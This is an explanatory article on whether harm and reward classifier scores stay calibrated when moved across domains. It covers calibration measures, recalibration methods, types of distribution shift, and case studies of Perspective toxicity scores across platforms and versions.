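# Whether reward and harm classifier scores stay calibrated across domains

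## What does it mean for a score to keep its meaning?

Websites, AI developers and researchers use machine-learning models to score text for things like how toxic a comment is, how dangerous a chatbot request is, or how good an answer is. Software then acts on the score, usually by comparing it with a fixed threshold. A score is *calibrated* when it matches observed frequencies, so that 80% of texts that score 0.8 for harm are harmful. Developers who check calibration tend to use text much like the text they built the model on, but other people then run the model on different kinds of text.

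Suppose a news site uses Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments*, which sends each reader comment to Perspective, a toxicity-scoring service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw. The plugin rejects any comment that scores above a threshold, which is 0.8 by default. The site then adds a chatbot and applies the same rule to its replies. If a reader's comment and a chatbot reply both score just over 0.8, the software blocks both. Is the reply as likely to be toxic as the comment?

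A toxicity score from Perspective is usually read as meaning the same thing wherever the comment came from. In *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025), for example, a score of 0.7 means that 7 in 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic. But Wu and Resnick (2024) point out in *Calibrate-Extrapolate* that Jigsaw trained Perspective on comments from forums such as Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, and chatbot replies are a different kind of text. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) checked Perspective against their own judgment on 100 web documents and 100 passages written by the language model GPT-2. They agreed with it on 88% of the documents and 80% of the GPT-2 passages, though the samples were small and three of the paper's authors did the rating.

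*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reports a fuller human evaluation, in which at least three annotators rated each passage from a standard language model and from versions altered to be less toxic. Models with lower average Perspective scores mostly had lower human toxicity ratings too, so the scores still ranked the models in roughly the right order. But most of the passages scoring above 0.75 from the most heavily altered models were false positives, so a high score no longer meant that a passage from those models was probably toxic.

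### Four kinds of scorer

Perspective is a *toxicity classifier*. It takes a text and returns a number between 0 and 1 that its makers present as a probability. OpenAI's moderation service does the same for each of several harm categories.

A *guard model* is a language model that its developers have trained to label prompts to a chatbot, or the chatbot's responses, as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard and WildGuard are examples. Its output is a word, so anyone who wants a probability has to look one step earlier. Before writing each token (a word or piece of a word), a language model computes a raw value, the *logit* z, for every token in its vocabulary. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, take the logits of the two label words and renormalise:

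p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe))

The calculation excludes every other word. If the model gave "unsafe" a probability of 0.06 and "safe" 0.02, with the remaining 0.92 spread over the rest of the vocabulary, the score would still be 0.75.

A *reward model* scores a response to a prompt with a number that has no upper or lower limit. Developers train it on pairs of responses that people have compared, so only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt has a direct interpretation. The scale has no natural zero, and a reward of 0.8 is not a probability.

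An *LLM judge* is a general-purpose language model prompted to give a rating. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) asked their judges to rate an answer's correctness with a single number from 0 to 1. They used the first number in the output as the score and entered 0.5 if there was no readable number. The rate of unreadable outputs reached 21% for one judge, so a 0.5 from that judge may be a rating or the default for an unreadable output.

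### Ranking, probability and error rates

A scorer's *source domain* is the text on which its developers fitted it. Someone who moves the scorer to a new *target domain* might hope for any of three things to carry over.

One part of a score's meaning is its ranking of texts, in which harmful texts should still tend to score above harmless ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a random harmful text scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking gets 1, and random scoring averages 0.5.

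A score's meaning can also be the probability attached to it. Wu and Resnick use the term *calibration curve* for the true share of harmful texts at each score in one domain. The curve is a straight diagonal for a perfectly calibrated scorer.

Error rates are measured at a threshold. The *true-positive rate* is the share of harmful texts that the threshold flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless texts that it flags.

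One of these can hold while another fails, as a toy example with invented numbers shows. In it, a scorer outputs only 0.8 or 0.2, the threshold is 0.5, and there are 100 texts from each of three places.

| | News comments (source) | Forum posts | Chatbot replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts at 0.8 (harmful among them) | 50 (40) | 10 (8) | 26 (8) |
| Texts at 0.2 (harmful among them) | 50 (10) | 90 (18) | 74 (2) |
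| Harmful share at 0.8 | 80% | 80% | 31% |
| Harmful share at 0.2 | 20% | 20% | 3% |
| True-positive rate | 80% | 31% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 3% | 20% |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

The scorer is perfectly calibrated on both the news comments and the forum posts, but the threshold catches fewer than a third of the harmful forum posts. On the chatbot replies, the ranking and both error rates are the same as on the news comments, but a reply that scores 0.8 has a 31% chance of being harmful.

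Wu and Resnick explain why, using two equivalent descriptions of how scores and true labels go together in a domain. The first gives the frequency of each score and the calibration curve. The second gives the *prevalence* (the share of texts that are harmful) and two score distributions, one for harmful texts and one for harmless texts. AUROC and the two error rates depend only on these two distributions, whereas the probability attached to a score also depends on prevalence. Between news comments and chatbot replies, the two distributions stayed fixed while prevalence fell from 50% to 10%. Between news comments and forum posts, the calibration curve stayed fixed while the frequency of each score changed. Real changes of domain come in several types and seldom leave one part of a description exactly fixed.

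Which property matters depends on how the scores are used. A developer who picks the best of ten answers to one prompt needs only the ranking to be correct. A researcher who adds up scores to estimate how much of a platform is toxic needs accurate probabilities but doesn't use a threshold.

A high AUROC on new text is compatible with any amount of miscalibration there, because AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the texts. Applying a strictly increasing function to every score preserves their order and any ties. Each comparison between a harmful and a harmless text therefore comes out as before, and AUROC cannot change. Afrin and Shihab state this as their first proposition. For example, halving every score in the news column leaves AUROC at 0.80, but 80% of the texts at the new score of 0.4 are harmful, and a threshold of 0.5 flags nothing.

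A good AUROC in each of two domains also doesn't guarantee a good AUROC on the mixture. A scorer might rank chatbot replies well and comments well, but score harmless replies above harmful comments. A site that puts both in one queue would then get a poor ranking.

### Putting a number on miscalibration

The most common summary of calibration is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. To compute it, we sort the texts into bins by score and take the absolute difference between each bin's average score and its true share of harmful texts. The ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of texts in each bin.

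Suppose a scorer gives 60 texts a score of 0.9 and 40 texts a score of 0.2. If 45 of the 60 are harmful, the true share is 45/60 = 0.75, which differs from the score by 0.15. If 8 of the 40 are harmful, the true share is 8/40 = 0.20, which matches the score. The expected calibration error (ECE), which weights each gap by its group's share of the texts, is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between each text's score and its label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless). Here it is 0.19. Replacing each 0.9 with the correct 0.75 would lower it only to about 0.18, because most of it comes from the scorer's inability to tell the texts within each group apart. A scorer that gave all 100 texts 0.53, the overall share of harmful ones, would have an ECE of zero but could not separate harmful texts from harmless ones. Its AUROC would be 0.5 and its Brier score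 about 0.25. Partly for this reason, Afrin and Shihab treat the Brier score as a primary measure and ECE as a secondary one. Across 448 transfers of a judge from one task to another, they found raw Brier scores on the new task from 0.125 to 0.875. Answering 0.5 every time would have scored 0.25. Each test had just 24 items, so the extremes are noisy.

ECE also depends on the bins. If 14 of the 40 low-scoring texts in the example were harmful, the gap in the lower bin would also be 0.15, but in the opposite direction, and the ECE would be 0.15. With all 100 texts in one bin, these errors would mostly cancel. The average score would be 0.62 and the harmful share 0.59, so the ECE would be only 0.03.

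*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard definition of calibration, which concerns the model's confidence in whichever class it predicts. Liu and colleagues use that definition in their tests of nine guard models on twelve datasets. A prompt with a 0.1 probability of being unsafe therefore counts as a prediction of "safe" with confidence 0.9. Suppose 50 prompts score 0.9 for harm and all of them are harmful, while another 50 score 0.1 and 10 of them are harmful. All 100 predictions then have confidence 0.9 and 90 are right, so the reported expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. But as probabilities of harm, both scores are too low by 0.1. A rise in the prevalence of harmful prompts makes scores too low in this way, and predicted-class ECE can miss the error.

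### Calibration belongs to a scorer and a domain together

Every quantity above is an average over some population of texts, so it may change when the population changes, even if the model stays the same. Afrin and Shihab describe calibration as "local to a distribution, not an intrinsic property of the judge".

This helps explain why papers disagree about whether Perspective's score is calibrated. Gehman and colleagues treat the score as a meaningful probability because Jigsaw had calibrated the model with isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 241 papers ahead of the service's closure at the end of 2026, calls the score uncalibrated and notes that Jigsaw normalised it against a dataset that was half toxic. These descriptions can both be true, because a score can be calibrated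 for a half-toxic population without being calibrated for any real one. Wu and Resnick estimated that about 8% of comments on news topics on Reddit and 13% on YouTube were toxic in 2022.

Whether a score is calibrated depends on how the label is defined as well as on the domain. If every comment scored 0.8 offended exactly eight in ten readers, the score would match the share of readers offended, but a majority vote would label 100% of those comments toxic.

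So a statement that scores are calibrated is incomplete on its own. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) announced scores that "more accurately represent the probability" of a policy violation and that would be more consistent across future models. The announcement does not specify the mix of texts for which the probability holds, though the service scores both user input and model output. OpenAI now warns in its documentation that custom policies built on the scores "may need recalibration over time" as it upgrades the model.

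### The standard repairs

Recalibration leaves the scorer alone and fits a map from its raw scores to probabilities, using a set of texts with known labels. Platt (1999) introduced the classic version for support vector machines, an older type of classifier whose output is not a probability. *Platt scaling* passes the raw output z through an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers:

q = σ(az + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

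The fitting procedure picks the a and b that make the known labels most likely. Lin, Lin and Weng explain in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines* that Platt also replaced the labels 0 and 1 with targets slightly above 0 and slightly below 1.

*Temperature scaling*, which Guo and colleagues applied to neural network calibration, computes q = σ(z/T), with the temperature T as its only parameter. A T above 1 moves every probability towards 0.5, and a T below 1 moves it away. Because T and b are constants, and a is positive in any sensible fit, both methods are strictly increasing maps and do not change AUROC.

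The earlier example shows why the second parameter helps. The logit of a score p is ln(p/(1 − p)), so 0.9 has a logit of ln 9. A temperature of 2 halves that to ln 3, which corresponds to the correct score of 0.75. But the same temperature raises the already correct 0.2 scores to 0.33. Platt scaling with a ≈ 0.69 and b ≈ −0.43 lowers the 0.9 scores to about 0.75 and keeps the 0.2 scores at about 0.2.

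Temperature scaling, which fits a single parameter, often reduces calibration error substantially. Guo and colleagues used it to cut the ECE of a 110-layer image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3%, and that of a news article classifier from 8.0% to 4.1%. They explicitly assumed that the training data, the labelled data used for calibration and the test data all come from the same distribution. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large comparison in which accuracy and calibration both deteriorated when the distribution shifted.

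## Why can a calibrated score become wrong when the text changes?

The distribution that recalibration relies on covers texts and labels together, so it can change in several ways. If x is a text and y is its label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), we can break it down in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y) × P(x | y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

The joint distribution of texts x and labels y equals P(y)P(x | y), which combines prevalence with the distribution of texts within each class. It also equals P(x)P(y | x), which combines the overall mix of texts with the chance that each text is harmful. *Label shift* changes P(y) but not P(x | y), *covariate shift* changes P(x) but not P(y | x), and *conditional shift* changes P(y | x) because people now label the same text differently. *Shift Happens* (2021) lists these three as prior probability shift, covariate shift and concept shift, and adds a fourth category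 in which both conditional distributions change.

The three shifts do different damage, even though the scorer stays the same throughout:

| | Label shift | Covariate shift | Conditional shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Prevalence | The mix of texts | The label that a given text gets |
| Ranking (AUROC) | Holds | Can change | Can change |
| Probability at a given score | Changes | Can change | Can change |
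| True- and false-positive rates | Hold | Can change | Can change |

### Label shift: the same kinds of harm, but more or less of it

Suppose a messaging app scores messages for how likely they are to be scams. A scammer decides to defraud someone and then writes the message, so the label comes first and causes the text. The app then launches in a country with fewer scammers. The prevalence of scams is lower there, but typical scams and typical honest messages look the same as before.

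*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes the same structure in medicine, where a disease causes the features a doctor observes and its prevalence varies between populations.

The assumption concerns texts, but it carries over to scores. Wu and Resnick show this by adding up over all possible texts:

P(s | y) = Σ P(s | x) × P(x | y)

The first factor on the right is fixed because the scorer is unchanged and sees only the text. The second is fixed by assumption. So the distribution of scores stays the same among harmful texts and among harmless texts. Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, points out that label shift still holds after any such reduction of the data, including to "flagged" and "not flagged".

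This is enough to work out what happens to the probabilities. The *odds* of harm are the probability that a text is harmful divided by the probability that it is harmless, so a probability of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4. By Bayes' rule, the odds at a score s are

P(y=1 | s) / P(y=0 | s) = [P(s | y=1) / P(s | y=0)] × [π / (1 − π)]

where π is the prevalence. Label shift leaves the first bracket alone and changes only the second. If prevalence moves from π_old to π_new, then

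new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] ÷ [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

The odds at every score get multiplied by the same number, which is the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old ones.

If a score of 0.8 is calibrated where half of all texts are harmful, it corresponds to about a 17% chance of harm where only 5% are. The prevalence odds fall from 1 to 0.05/0.95 = 1/19, so the odds of harm at that score fall from 4 to 4/19, which is a probability of 4/23. At the new prevalence, a text would need a score of about 0.987 to have an 80% chance of being harmful.

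Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, gives the same rule in terms of probabilities and notes that it is popular in credit risk management, where lenders adjust estimated default probabilities to a new overall default rate. The rule multiplies the odds by a constant, which adds a constant to the logit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast decision models, uses this logit form in a worked example. Platt scaling can absorb the added constant by changing b, but temperature scaling can't because it only multiplies the logit. In the guide's constructed example, label shift raises the ECE from 0.01 to 0.15 while accuracy drops only modestly, so monitoring accuracy alone could miss most of the problem.

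AUROC and the two error rates depend only on the score distributions within each class, so label shift leaves all three alone. Tasche turns this into a test: if AUROC differs between source and target, the change cannot be pure label shift. (With small samples, of course, it may differ by chance.)

But a moderator who reviews flagged texts sees something else, namely *precision*, the share of flagged texts that are harmful. With true-positive rate TPR and false-positive rate FPR,

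precision = TPR × π / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π))

Suppose a threshold catches 90% of harmful texts and flags 5% of harmless ones. This is what happens to 10,000 texts as prevalence falls:

| Prevalence | Harmful texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged | Precision | True share harmful at a score of 0.8 (calibrated at 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% | 80% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% | 31% |
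| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% | 17% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% | 4% |

With the same scorer, threshold and error rates, nearly every flag is correct at 50% prevalence, but more than five in six are false alarms at 1%. This matters because developers often build scorers on data with far more positives than real traffic contains. Flores and colleagues note that medical developers do this intentionally, and Jigsaw's half-toxic dataset for Perspective is an example from harm detection.

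Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, measured this kind of precision loss in a system that sorts user requests by intent and acts only when its confidence is high enough. They aimed for a precision of 0.90. When they raised the share of out-of-scope requests to 30% and left the policy unchanged, precision fell to 0.753. Reweighting the data to the exact new proportions raised precision to 0.935, but the system then acted on only 45.5% of requests.

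When ECE is pooled over all items, it also depends on prevalence, here the share of items that are harmful. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models as content moderators, reports the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B separately for harmful and benign items. The model flags too much, so its ECE was 0.030 on harmful items, where a confident flag is correct, and 0.730 on benign ones. Its overall ECE would therefore be close to 0.03 on traffic that was almost all harmful and close to 0.73 on traffic that was almost all benign.

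Small changes in prevalence affect calibration much less. A fall from 50% to 40% multiplies the odds by two thirds, so a score of 0.8 comes to mean 73%. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) tested text classifiers under moderate changes in class proportions, on datasets including the hate-speech collection HateXplain. Under moderate shift, the confidence threshold chosen to accept 80% of examples was close to the one chosen without shift. The difference between the two classifiers compared was much larger. Moving from a half-harmful benchmark to live traffic with 1% harmful texts has a far greater effect than these moderate shifts, because it divides the odds by 99.

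### Covariate shift: the same judgments on a different mix of texts

Now suppose that a comment counts as toxic if most readers would find it toxic, so the text causes the label. Wu and Resnick give the example of shoppers judging whether a product review is helpful from things like its length and politeness. If a scorer moves from a news site to a gaming forum, the mix of comments changes, but we can suppose that readers would judge any given comment as before.

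Under covariate shift, the mix of texts changes but the probability of harm given the *whole text* is assumed to stay the same. Tasche's 2025 paper calls this "rather benign in principle", because a model that gave the true probability for each text would need no change. The 2022 paper has a section titled "Covariate Shift is Fragile", which is also right, because users of a scorer see only the score, and many different texts get the same score. When the mix of texts behind a score changes, the probability of harm given that score can change too.

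Suppose that two types of comment both score 0.5. One type is the veiled insult, which readers find toxic 80% of the time. The other is friendly swearing between players, which they find toxic 20% of the time. On the news site, the comments that score 0.5 are half one type and half the other, so the true share of toxic comments among them is

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%

and the score is perfectly calibrated. On the gaming forum, only a tenth of the comments at that score are veiled insults:

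0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20% = 26%

No reader has changed their mind about any comment, but a score of 0.5 now means 26%.

Wu and Resnick derive the general result from the same sum:

P(y | s) = Σ P(y | x) × P(x | s)

Under covariate shift, the probability of a label given the text stays the same, but the mix of texts that share a score can change. So even if the text causes the label, we need a further assumption to conclude that the calibration curve is stable.

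In the simplest case, a score stays calibrated under covariate shift because all texts with the same score have the same probability of harm, so the mix of texts at each score makes no difference. Statisticians call such a score *sufficient*, meaning that once we know the score, reading the text would not help us predict the label. Wu and Resnick mention a stricter version, in which each score corresponds to only one possible text. Tasche proves that sufficiency is also necessary for the calibration curve to stay the same under every covariate shift that introduces no texts impossible in the source. Without sufficiency, the curve can still stay the same in a particular target domain if the mix at each score happens not to change.

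Sufficiency is hard to achieve with one number that summarises a whole comment. It fails whenever a scorer overrates one style of text and underrates another, and the two errors cancel on the source data. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 11 language models on reasoning tasks. The models were overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. An adjustment fitted to one mix of tasks would therefore leave the models overconfident on a mix with more hard tasks and underconfident on a mix with more of the easiest ones.

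*Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) used a language model with no task-specific training to score the toxicity of 142,658 comments. When the model gave a probability of 0.97 that a comment was toxic, on average only 0.49 of human raters agreed. The ECE was 0.25 over all comments and 0.33 on the part that represented natural traffic. Isotonic recalibration, which can fit any non-decreasing curve, reduced the natural-traffic ECE only to 0.13. With this much data, a remaining error of that size suggests either that the fitted curve was wrong for natural traffic or that the true curve decreases in places.

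Reducing the score further to a yes-or-no flag causes the same problem again, because the share of flagged texts that are harmful depends on the mix of scores above the threshold. Suppose a score is sufficient and perfectly calibrated, the threshold is 0.5, and flagged texts score either 0.6 or 0.9. If the two scores are equally common, 75% of flagged texts are harmful. If nine in ten flagged texts score 0.6, only 63% are harmful, even though both scores are still correct.

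Ranking and error rates can also change while the calibration curve stays fixed, as they did for the forum posts in the toy example above. Most of those posts scored 0.2, which was below the threshold. Only a small share of these low-scoring posts were harmful, but there were so many of them that the threshold missed most of the harmful posts.

*Shift Happens* notes that covariate shift can also hurt any classifier that is not already the best possible one. A scorer learns P(y | x) mostly from the kinds of text that were common in its training data, and it may be badly wrong about rare kinds. Those errors hardly affect its average performance in the training domain, but they can dominate the average in a target domain where those kinds of text are common.

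### Does the label come first, or the text?

Whether a toxicity label comes before or after the text depends on the instructions that the annotators received, since the same comment can be labeled for the writer's intent or for readers' reactions. If "toxic" means that the writer set out to hurt someone, the label comes first, and we should expect stable score distributions within each class. If it means that most readers would object, the text comes first, and we can hope for a stable calibration curve if the score is close to sufficient.

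The choice of assumption can matter a great deal. Wu and Resnick simulated both cases and estimated the prevalence of positive items in a target dataset from the scores alone, assuming either a stable calibration curve or two stable score distributions.

In one set of simulations, the score distributions were stable and prevalence rose from 20% to 60%. Wrongly carrying over the old calibration curve gave an estimate of 53% with a strong classifier but only 24% with a weak one. In the other set, the calibration curve was stable. Wrongly assuming stable score distributions gave an estimate of 63% with the strong classifier, where the true prevalence was 60%, and 98% with the weak one, where it was 33%. The right assumption gave good estimates with either classifier.

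The kind of shift we assume matters less when the classifier is strong. A perfect classifier would score every harmful text 1 and every harmless text 0. Its calibration curve and its two score distributions would be stable under either kind of shift, so it wouldn't matter which kind we assumed. The more the scores of harmful and harmless texts overlap, the more the conclusion depends on that assumption.

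### Conditional shift: the same text gets a different label

Communities differ in what they accept. On a forum for members of a minority, moderators may leave up a sentence containing a slur that members use about themselves, while a news site's moderators would remove it. Safety policies differ too. A question about the lethal dose of a common medicine might be allowed in a tool for hospital pharmacists and forbidden in a homework helper for children. In the causal picture, the domain now has an arrow directly to the label, so the correct label can change while the text and its score stay the same.

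Label shift also changes the probability that an ambiguous text is harmful. For example, "Can you confirm your account number?" is less likely to be a scam where there are fewer scammers. But label shift multiplies the odds of harm for every text by the same factor, which we can calculate from the prevalence of harm in each domain. No single factor describes the effect of a new policy, which can make some texts more acceptable and others less acceptable while leaving the rest unchanged.

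Reweighting cannot correct for a change in labeling policy. It counts some source texts more heavily than others so that the source data resembles the target data. Suppose each text scoring 0.8 had an 80% chance of a "harmful" label under the old policy and has a 30% chance under the new one. However we weight the source texts that score 0.8, their average chance of a "harmful" label stays at 80%, because their labels come from the old policy.

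The shift may not be visible in the distribution of scores or the overall prevalence. Afrin and Shihab construct a case in which half the items score 1/4 and half score 3/4, and both scores are correct in the original domain. In the new domain, items scoring 1/4 are positive three quarters of the time, and items scoring 3/4 are positive one quarter of the time. The distribution of scores is unchanged and prevalence is still 50%, but each score is now wrong by 0.5, and AUROC has fallen from 0.75 to 0.25.

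Simulations based on real scores from twelve LLM judges also included a reversal like this. The average Brier score on the target was 0.314 with ordinary Platt scaling fitted on the source, 0.313 with estimated weights, and 0.314 with exactly correct weights. The weighting itself worked, since estimated weights cut the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256 in a covariate shift designed to require weighting.

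Few real policy changes are this extreme. A new policy might be stricter overall, so that texts with higher scores are still more likely to break the rules. The scores can then still be useful for ranking texts, but the probabilities and error rates need to be re-estimated with labels made under the new policy. If the new policy reverses some judgments, as with the reclaimed slur, those texts will also be ranked wrongly.

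Even with fresh labels, a system may have to act on far fewer requests to regain its precision. Priye and colleagues changed the outcomes in their intent-sorting system while leaving the mix of requests alone. At what they call 5% severity, recalibrating with new labels brought precision back to 0.913, but only by roughly halving the share of requests the system acted on. At 10%, the recalibrated system acted on no requests at all. Monitoring was also slow, detecting a 2.5% shift within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

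### How much calibration do models lose in practice?

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) reported the best-known early measurements in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They trained classifiers on images, newsgroup posts and online advertising data, then tested them on increasingly altered data. For two of the image collections, they used 16 kinds of distortion at five intensities each. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion increased, whichever method they used to estimate uncertainty. Temperature scaling fitted on undistorted data worked well for small shifts, but its ECE rose significantly for larger ones. When they replaced some of the advertising inputs with random values, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score than no recalibration at all. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks performed best under these shifts, but accuracy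 and calibration still declined.

These were small networks by current standards, and blurring an image is not much like moving to another website. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a closer equivalent for language models. Its authors took ten measures of a model's confidence in its own answers and fitted a map from each measure to the probability that the answer was correct. They fitted the map on one set of questions and tested it on others. TriviaQA covers general knowledge, SciQ covers science, and PopQA asks about obscure people and things. These are the average ECEs for Ministral-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters:

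| Map fitted on | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on SciQ | Tested on PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| TriviaQA | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| SciQ | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| PopQA | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

Average ECE was about 0.32 without a calibration map, about 0.18 with a map fitted on a different question set, and about 0.10 with a map fitted on the same kind of questions. Using a map from another set therefore lost more than a third of the benefit, but it was still better than using no map in every case, unlike in the advertising experiment. Transfer was best between TriviaQA and SciQ and worse to or from PopQA, which the paper attributes to PopQA's unusual subjects. All three sets consist of short factual questions with clear answers, so this is a fairly easy test compared with moving a harm score from forum comments to chatbot replies.

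Ranking can also get worse when the domain changes. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) found AUROC 15% to 22% lower on a question set outside the models' usual domain than on in-domain benchmarks.

A fixed threshold can fail more abruptly. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a larger model's internal activations, to predict whether a video model had seen enough of a clip to answer a question. On an external benchmark, the probe's accuracy was 14% at the threshold carried over from the original data and 87% at a threshold chosen on the new data. The improvement may be less meaningful than it looks, because the two figures add up to about 100%. We would see this if the old threshold put nearly every clip in the rarer class and the new one put nearly every clip in the more common class.

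Tests on data like the training data may also reveal little about which scorers will stay reliable on other data. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes to estimate language models' uncertainty and found that current methods did poorly on anything beyond closely related data. A probe's performance on less familiar data depended on choices such as which internal features it read and what signal its developers trained it on. Those choices made almost no visible difference on data like the training data.

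## Do toxicity scores mean the same across platforms, languages and years?

Perspective is a good test case because so many people have used it on text unlike its training data. Jigsaw launched it in 2017 and never charged for it, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Hartmann and colleagues found researchers using it to study arguments on social media, filter language models' training data and grade the models' output.

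### What was the score supposed to mean?

Jigsaw defines a toxic comment in Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the people who labeled the training data had looser instructions, which let them label a comment toxic if it was either rude or likely to make someone leave.

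Explanations of Perspective's toxicity score differ. Conversation AI, the research initiative that created the models, said the first version scored a text by its similarity to comments that people had called toxic. Perspective's documentation, as quoted by a user on GitHub, described the score as a probability, with 0.8 meaning that 8 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic. Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2024), in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, interpret it as roughly the share of users who would judge a message toxic. But Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *Toxic Bias*, write that the score has no meaning in absolute terms.

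The 8-in-10 reading depends on which ten people are asked. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic. A score that matched the share of people in one of these groups who found a comment toxic would be wrong for the general public.

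Jigsaw's normalisation against a half-toxic dataset is a bigger problem. Suppose the scores were perfectly calibrated on that dataset, and that real platforms differed from it only in prevalence. We can then apply the label-shift rule to the prevalences that Wu and Resnick estimated for comments on news topics in 2022. The table gives the chance that a comment is toxic:

| Perspective score | Reddit (7.75% toxic) | Twitter/X (9.39% toxic) | YouTube (12.93% toxic) |
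|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 9% | 13% |
| 0.7 | 16% | 19% | 26% |
| 0.9 | 43% | 48% | 57% |

Nogara and colleagues report that texts are usually called toxic above a threshold between 0.5 and 0.7, and Jigsaw recommended 0.7. On these assumptions, a comment that scored just 0.5 or 0.7 would probably be harmless on all three platforms. It would be more likely to be toxic on YouTube than on Reddit, simply because YouTube has more toxic comments.

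Text length also affects scores. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each input, a limit that Hartmann and colleagues say its documentation omitted. That was enough for an ordinary tweet, but an insult in the last paragraph of a long forum post or chatbot reply had no effect on the score.

### The same news stories on three platforms

Wu and Resnick measured calibration curves using comments on the same news stories from different platforms. Each day they collected the 1,000 most engaging links on Facebook and on Twitter/X and kept those about hard news, such as politics and economics. They then gathered comments on each story from Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube and used the same number from each, so a platform could not appear more toxic just because its users commented more on the angriest stories.

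The calibration samples contained 1,144 comments from Reddit, 1,154 from Twitter/X and 1,162 from YouTube, all posted in August 2021. The samples overrepresented some score ranges, which doesn't distort a calibration curve because the curve describes each score separately. Five US crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test labeled each comment, and the majority decided its final label. The workers used the same definition of toxicity as the people who labeled Perspective's training data.

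All three curves lay entirely below the diagonal, so the scores were too high everywhere. For example, fewer than half of the comments scoring 0.5 were toxic. The curves were similar, but a YouTube comment scoring 0.5 was more likely to be toxic than a Reddit or Twitter/X comment with the same score. We would expect a difference in this direction from the prevalences in the table above, though prevalence may not fully explain it.

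The curves are also hard to reconcile with the idea that a score of 0.8 means 8 in 10 readers would call the comment toxic. If exactly 7 in 10 readers would call each comment scoring 0.7 toxic, a majority of five random readers would do so about 84% of the time. The curve at 0.7 should then have been well above the diagonal.

In May 2022, Jigsaw's Perspective started returning much lower scores for many comments. Wu and Resnick noticed the change and treat the service before and after that month as two classifiers. They ran both on the labeled comments from 2021. The new scores were still too high, but they were better calibrated overall. But a website that removed comments scoring above a fixed threshold would have started removing fewer, even if its users were writing exactly as before.

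Wu and Resnick had no labels from 2022, so they made weekly estimates for that year by carrying over either the calibration curves or the two score distributions from August 2021. Towards the end of 2022, Twitter/X came out as more toxic than Reddit with the calibration curves but less toxic with the score distributions. Sampling uncertainty was small compared with this disagreement. Adding up the raw scores as if they were probabilities gave estimates far too high on every platform.

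The switch between versions of Perspective in May 2022 gives some reason to prefer the calibration curves. With a separate curve for each version, the estimated prevalence of toxicity barely changed at the switch, whereas the estimates based on score distributions dropped sharply. Toxicity itself probably didn't fall that sharply in the same week. But this only tests whether the estimates are consistent across versions, and labels from 2022 would be needed to check whether the 2021 curves were still accurate.

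Other work on Twitter suggests that the ranking held up better than the probabilities. *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (2021) compared Perspective with crowdworkers' labels on randomly selected tweets, again using Perspective's own definition of toxicity. The AUROC was 0.86 overall and 0.95 on the tweets where the annotators reached a consensus. In *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection* (2020), Vidgen, Hale and colleagues found that raw scores aligned poorly with human evaluations of tweets directed at candidates in the UK's 2017 general election. They proposed recalibrating the scores with newly labeled tweets.

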